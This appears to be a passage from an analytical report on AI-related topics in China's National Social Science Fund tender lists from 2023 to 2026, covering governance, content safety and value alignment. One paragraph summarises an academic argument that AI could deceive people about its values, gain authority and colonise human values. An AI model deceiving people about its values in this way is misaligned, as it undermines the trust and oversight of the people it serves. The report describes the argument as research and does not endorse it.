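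Other state bodies moved faster. On 8 February, the Education Ministry (2023) asked universities for suggestions for its own major projects by 28 February. Its tender notice followed on 4 July, with a guide whose 50 topics included generative AI as a driver of the digital economy (no. 22) and the cybersecurity risks of new-generation AI (no. 16). In March, the ministry's guide for research by university counsellors already had a topic on ChatGPT's effect on ideological and political work with students. The State Language Commission (2023) listed the evaluation of large language models and the safety and ethics of their "language behaviour".

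So universities could produce a proposal on generative AI within three months of ChatGPT's release. The ministry made this easier by asking for a rationale of at most 500 characters, whereas the fund had asked for about 3,000 in 2020. If the fund kept its longer requirement and collected suggestions at around the same time or earlier, few scholars would have had a rationale of that length ready. This would explain why the proposals it received contained little on generative AI, but not why nobody added the subject later.

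Officials must have added, or at least reworded, two of the titles very late. No. 3 on the list is about "Xi Jinping Thought on Culture", a phrase the Party introduced at a conference on 7 and 8 October 2023, less than two weeks before the call. No. 56 is on "new quality productive forces", a term Xi had first used in September. Officials made no such change for generative AI, although the government had just issued national rules on it.

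The rule against repeating funded projects is a less convincing explanation. It did not prevent overlap between the two tenders, since a study of Dutch-held archives on foreign legations in China appears under an identical title in the ministry's guide (no. 39) and on the fund's list (no. 228). The ministry's topic on generative AI was about economic growth, so a topic on law or ethics would not have repeated it.

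The funds may also have divided the work between them. In January 2024, the National Natural Science Foundation took applications for research on generative AI under the call *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*. The topics included aligning large models with human values and making them safe, and the call offered six one-year projects at 500,000 yuan each. Technical research on alignment clearly belonged there, but that gave social scientists no reason to avoid studying the social side.

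The term's absence also does not prove that the list left out the subject. ChatGPT was the most prominent "disruptive" use of AI in 2023, and a bidder for no. 185 could hardly have ignored it. Whoever worded the topic may even have had ChatGPT in mind.

Most likely, the collection of topics came too early for many good proposals, and officials then saw no need to correct this. They updated the list for Xi's new phrases within days or weeks, but let a technology that had prompted national regulation wait for the next round.

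## The 2024 and 2025 lists: generative AI, content control and value alignment

The 2024 tender came about six months after the 2023 one, and this time the list included generative AI. *2024年国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题* (2024) has 375 topics. Fourteen of them name AI, twice as many as the year before, and six concern its governance. The 2025 list is shorter, at 315 topics, but also has 14 that name AI, and seven concern its governance.

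| Year | No. | AI governance topic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 134 | The challenge of AI "deepfakes" to criminal justice, and responses |
| 2024 | 139 | Legal questions in the development of new-generation generative AI |
| 2024 | 184 | Social effects of big data, the internet and AI, and governance of the risks (directional) |
| 2024 | 185 | Risks of generative AI in communication, and their governance |
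| 2024 | 216 | The effect of AI-produced content on public opinion, and its governance |
| 2024 | 315 | Trends in the international governance of AI, and responses |
| 2025 | 23 | Ethics of intellectual property under technological change through AI |
| 2025 | 25 | Value alignment of generative AI |
| 2025 | 163 | Trends in the international governance of AI, and responses |
| 2025 | 225 | Content safety risks of generative AI, and a system of regulation |
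| 2025 | 226 | How the main developed countries govern big data and AI |
| 2025 | 254 | The challenge of AI "deepfakes" to criminal justice, and responses |
| 2025 | 257 | Copyright law when AI drives creative work |

The increase from six AI topics in 2024 to seven in 2025 means little. Two of the 2025 topics are repeats from 2024, and two others are about who owns creative work. It is also hard to say how much No. 184 should count, because it is a directional topic and a project purely about the internet would have fitted it.

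### Industry, jobs and research tools

The other 15 AI topics on the two lists are mostly about using AI or adapting to it. In 2024 the economic topics lean towards using AI. No. 64 is about innovation and industrial upgrading driven by large models, no. 103 is about controlling financial risk with AI, and no. 84 is about using AI to identify promising future industries. No. 57, on AI's effects on the economy and society, is more open-ended.

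In 2025, one economic topic covers tax and public spending support for AI (no. 155) and another covers AI's effect on the structure of the labour market (no. 161). Three more titles that year deal with digital technology's effect on employment without naming AI (nos. 172, 270 and 272). Work was evidently a growing concern. No. 161 is left out of the governance count because its "policy responses" are to changes in the labour market and need not involve rules for AI. A looser definition of governance could include it, along with nos. 57, 164 (health information) and 275 (young people), whose titles also end in some form of "responses".

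In several topics, AI is a research tool or a new setting for an old discipline, as in those on the ageing of language ability (2024, no. 257), archives (2024, no. 375) and libraries (2025, no. 313). The 2025 list also includes another study of grammar and AI (no. 103), eight years after the first.

### What machines write and what people believe

Content is the most common concern in the governance topics. No. 216 in 2024 (人工智能生产内容对舆论生态的挑战、影响与治理研究) covers how AI-produced content affects the "ecology of public opinion" and how to govern it. No. 220 on the same list concerns false information about China in an "international public opinion war", and no. 185 covers the risks of generative AI in communication more generally. In 2025, no. 275 is on how AI "content production" affects the social attitudes of young people.

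Some of these problems would worry any government. A deepfake can enter a criminal trial as evidence, and once judges know that such fakes exist, a defendant can claim that a genuine recording is fake. But the lists probably emphasise public opinion partly because the fund is under the propaganda department, whose job includes managing public opinion. A labour or industry ministry drawing up its own list might well have included fewer topics on content.

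Three 2025 titles contain the word "algorithm" (算法), up from one in 2024. No. 195 is on how platforms manage their algorithms, no. 224 is on how "big-data algorithms" affect political security, and no. 246 is on the law for governing algorithms. The last two mention neither AI nor content. No. 240, on the legal status of "digital subjects", may be about whether an AI agent or virtual person can hold rights and duties, or only about how the law recognises people's identities online.

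### Safety, security and the Third Plenum

In July 2024 the Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform with two passages on controlling AI. One, in a section on internet governance, was about improving the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI. The other called for a system of AI safety oversight (人工智能安全监管制度) and appeared alongside public safety measures, such as those for food and medicines.

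On 26 August, the National Office opened a special tender on the plenum with the notice *研究阐释党的二十届三中全会精神国家社会科学基金重大专项招标公告* (2024). Teams had a month to bid and two to three years to finish, so the Office seems to have wanted results sooner than from an ordinary major project. Of the 121 topics, only no. 96, on "the laws of development and management mechanisms of generative AI", names AI. It comes between a topic on managing news and online opinion together (no. 95) and one on international communication (no. 97). The Office thus made the first passage a topic and left out the second. A bidder could have worked AI safety into the topic on national security systems (no. 113) or the one on major public emergencies (no. 114), but neither title mentions it.

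The closest match to the second passage is no. 225 on the 2025 main list (生成式人工智能内容安全风险挑战与监管制度研究), which has both 安全 and 监管制度, "system of regulation", in its title. The main list certainly borrowed from the special tender, since it repeats two of that tender's titles unchanged, on reforming cultural institutions and on property development, as nos. 205 and 206. No. 225 may therefore well come from the plenum's call for oversight. If so, the title narrows that call by adding the word "content" (内容) before 安全.

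The meaning of 安全 in no. 225 depends on context. No. 225 is the only one of the 28 AI-named titles from these two years to contain the word. Fourteen other titles on the 2025 list contain it, and in nearly all of them it clearly means security, whether of energy, food, the seas or the state's data. The entry just before no. 225 concerns political security, which in official use covers the Party's rule and the socialist system.

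"Content safety" is broader than that. The government's 2023 rules for generative AI services ban output that incites subversion or separatism, as well as pornography, the promotion of violence, ethnic hatred and harmful falsehoods. A project under no. 225 could therefore be about political censorship, protecting children from obscene chatbots, or both.

Chinese academics use the word 安全 in quite different ways. Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao (2025), writing in a psychology journal, call value alignment one of the core problems of AI 安全. They use the word to mean safety, and the danger is a system that doesn't behave as people intend. Yang Xiaotong (2025), a researcher in philosophy at Zhejiang University, writes about ideological 安全. For Yang, the danger is that the values carried in a generative system's training data, design and interface may weaken people's attachment to mainstream values.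 Judging by the topics listed around it, no. 225 is closer to Yang's concern. No AI title on either list is clearly about a model that helps someone build a weapon, deceives its operators or escapes their control, though "risk governance" in no. 184 could cover such work.

### Whose values?

Topic No. 25 in the 2025 list, on the value alignment of generative AI, is the only title that uses a term from technical AI safety. In their Chinese survey *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (2024), Ji Jiaming and colleagues at Peking University write that AI systems should follow human intentions as well as values. They divide alignment into four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They warn that a failure of alignment could be catastrophic, and cite the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and public figures ranked the risk of extinction from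 AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In this technical sense, alignment is largely a problem of method. Engineers need a way to build a chosen standard into a system and a way to check that it is there, and they can make progress on both without settling which standard is right. A philosopher is likely to begin with that question. No. 25 is listed beside topics on the ethics of intellectual property and the aesthetics of AI content, which suggests that a philosopher proposed it.

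In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, an article on the Chinese model DeepSeek, the Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin argues that alignment is difficult because people disagree about values, so there is no single pattern of "human" behaviour for a machine to match. Xu wants an aligned system to keep the preconceptions (前见) that reflect the variety of human cultures and filter out harmful prejudices (偏见). Xu defines a prejudice as a preconception that an agent clings to despite striking counterexamples, so identifying one depends on how the agent handles evidence rather than on what it believes. Xu argues that large language models can't make this distinction because their design is based on imitating outward behaviour, and that a different kind of AI is needed.

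The proposal is attractive because nobody has to draw up a list of forbidden opinions, but it works best for beliefs about facts. It is hard to say what would count as a counterexample to the view that loyalty to family comes before fairness to strangers, and alignment is contentious because of disagreements like this.

In *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the journalism scholars Hu Zhengrong and Yan Jiaqi had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 write 720 commentaries on 120 major international news stories from 2012 to 2023, with different values specified in the prompts. ERNIE Bot's own values were closer to those that the Chinese mainstream promotes, while GPT-4 Turbo was better at adopting a set of values on request. A model that adopts whatever values its user requests is well aligned with that user but, for the same reason,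 poorly aligned with a state that wants one set of values upheld. The study covers only two models, both now old, and one kind of writing.

The 2023 rules officially settle whose values apply to services offered to the Chinese public, because they require providers to uphold the "core socialist values". No. 25 uses the same word for "values", 价值观, but this is weak evidence that it means the official ones, since Jin and Liu also use that word for alignment in the technical sense. The core values are twelve words, including harmony, freedom, patriotism and honesty, and an engineer would still have to decide what a model should write when they conflict.

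A bidder could even have argued against alignment as usually understood. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue of Southeast University, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, warn that AI can instead bring human values into line with its own. In their account, AI first deceives people about its values, people then hand over authority to it, and its values finally colonise theirs. They propose treating both humans and AI as subjects and seeking a balance between them. Tian, writing under the fund's 2020 topic on ethical risks, concluded by contrast that AI agents can't become more than tools. The proposal also seems odd, because granting AI the standing of a subject could make it easier for people to hand over authority.

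It is unclear who won no. 25, or whether two teams won it, which the 2025 terms allowed. The National Office had announced that year's awards by early January 2026, when Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (2026), in *SUFE COB Secures Two National Social Science Fund Major Projects for 2025*, reported winning nos. 162 and 191. Peking University's law school (2025) lists its award for no. 243, on unfair competition online, under its original title and with a due date of December 2029. If no. 25 has a similar timetable, its main results are still years away. The winning bid would be the most useful document, because the 2025 call required each team to explain in at most 300 characters what problem it meant to solve.

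### Titles that come back

Three AI topics each appear on two lists in the same words. The one on AI and national power was no. 313 in 2023 and no. 307 in 2024. The one on international governance was no. 315 in 2024 and no. 163 in 2025, and the one on deepfakes was no. 134 in 2024 and no. 254 in 2025. The 35 AI entries from 2023 to 2025 therefore cover 32 different topics.

AI topics aren't the only ones repeated. At least 16 other titles from 2024 appear word for word on the 2025 list, on subjects as varied as Western racism, the Shang civilisation and the indebted companies through which local governments borrow. The fund has a rule against repeating funded projects, which also appears in the call for suggestions for its 2026 arts list, so the simplest explanation is that these topics found no winner the first time. Under the 2024 terms a topic normally had one winner at most, and it could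 have none if the bids were weak. The Office may instead have wanted a second team on the same question, but from 2025 it could pick two winners in one round. The names of the 2023 and 2024 winners would show which explanation is right.

If the topics did go unfilled, their return is better evidence of official interest than a first appearance, because someone chose to offer them again after disappointing bids. It would also mean that scholars were less keen, or less well prepared, than the counts suggest. International governance was listed among topics on international relations in 2024, and between topics on the creative industries and health information in 2025. If it went unfilled the first time, the Office may have been looking for different bidders.

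### The Fourth Plenum and 2026

In October 2025 the Fourth Plenum adopted recommendations for the five-year plan that starts in 2026, and another special tender followed in December. *研究阐释党的二十届四中全会精神重大专项招标选题* (2025) has 124 topics, two of which mention AI. No. 25 is on AI leading a change in how research is done. No. 26 (加强人工智能治理的法制体系与伦理准则研究) is on the legal system and ethical norms for stronger AI governance, and its title is the most explicit about AI governance in any of these tenders.

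Both follow the plenum's text closely. The Party wrote most of the words, so there is little question of whether the titles reflect officials or professors. A third topic, No. 104, also covers AI without mentioning it. It is on building national security capacity in "emerging fields", which in the plenum's recommendations include AI, biology, space and the deep sea. 安全 again means "security" here.

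The 2026 research directions for annual projects also pair AI governance with AI-driven change in social science research methods. Another direction is the effect of digital technology on jobs and ways of life. According to Sun Yat-sen University's guidance, there is no longer a topic guide for each discipline, so the titles of annual projects will reflect scholars' own interests more than the Office's priorities compared with earlier years.

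The yearly counts stop at 2025. A main tender for 2026 was at least planned by July, when the call for nearly finished books mentioned applicants for that year's major projects.

Of the 22 topics on the separate arts list for 2026, only the last, on ethical norms and cultural security, names AI, though no. 19 is about design as "co-creation by humans and intelligence" (人智共创). Suggestions for this list had to be justified in no more than 400 characters, far fewer than the main list required in 2020, so it should have been easier to propose something new. The arts call is stricter about bids. Except under directional topics, teams may not change the wording, so the winner of no. 22 must cover both ethics and cultural security in one project.
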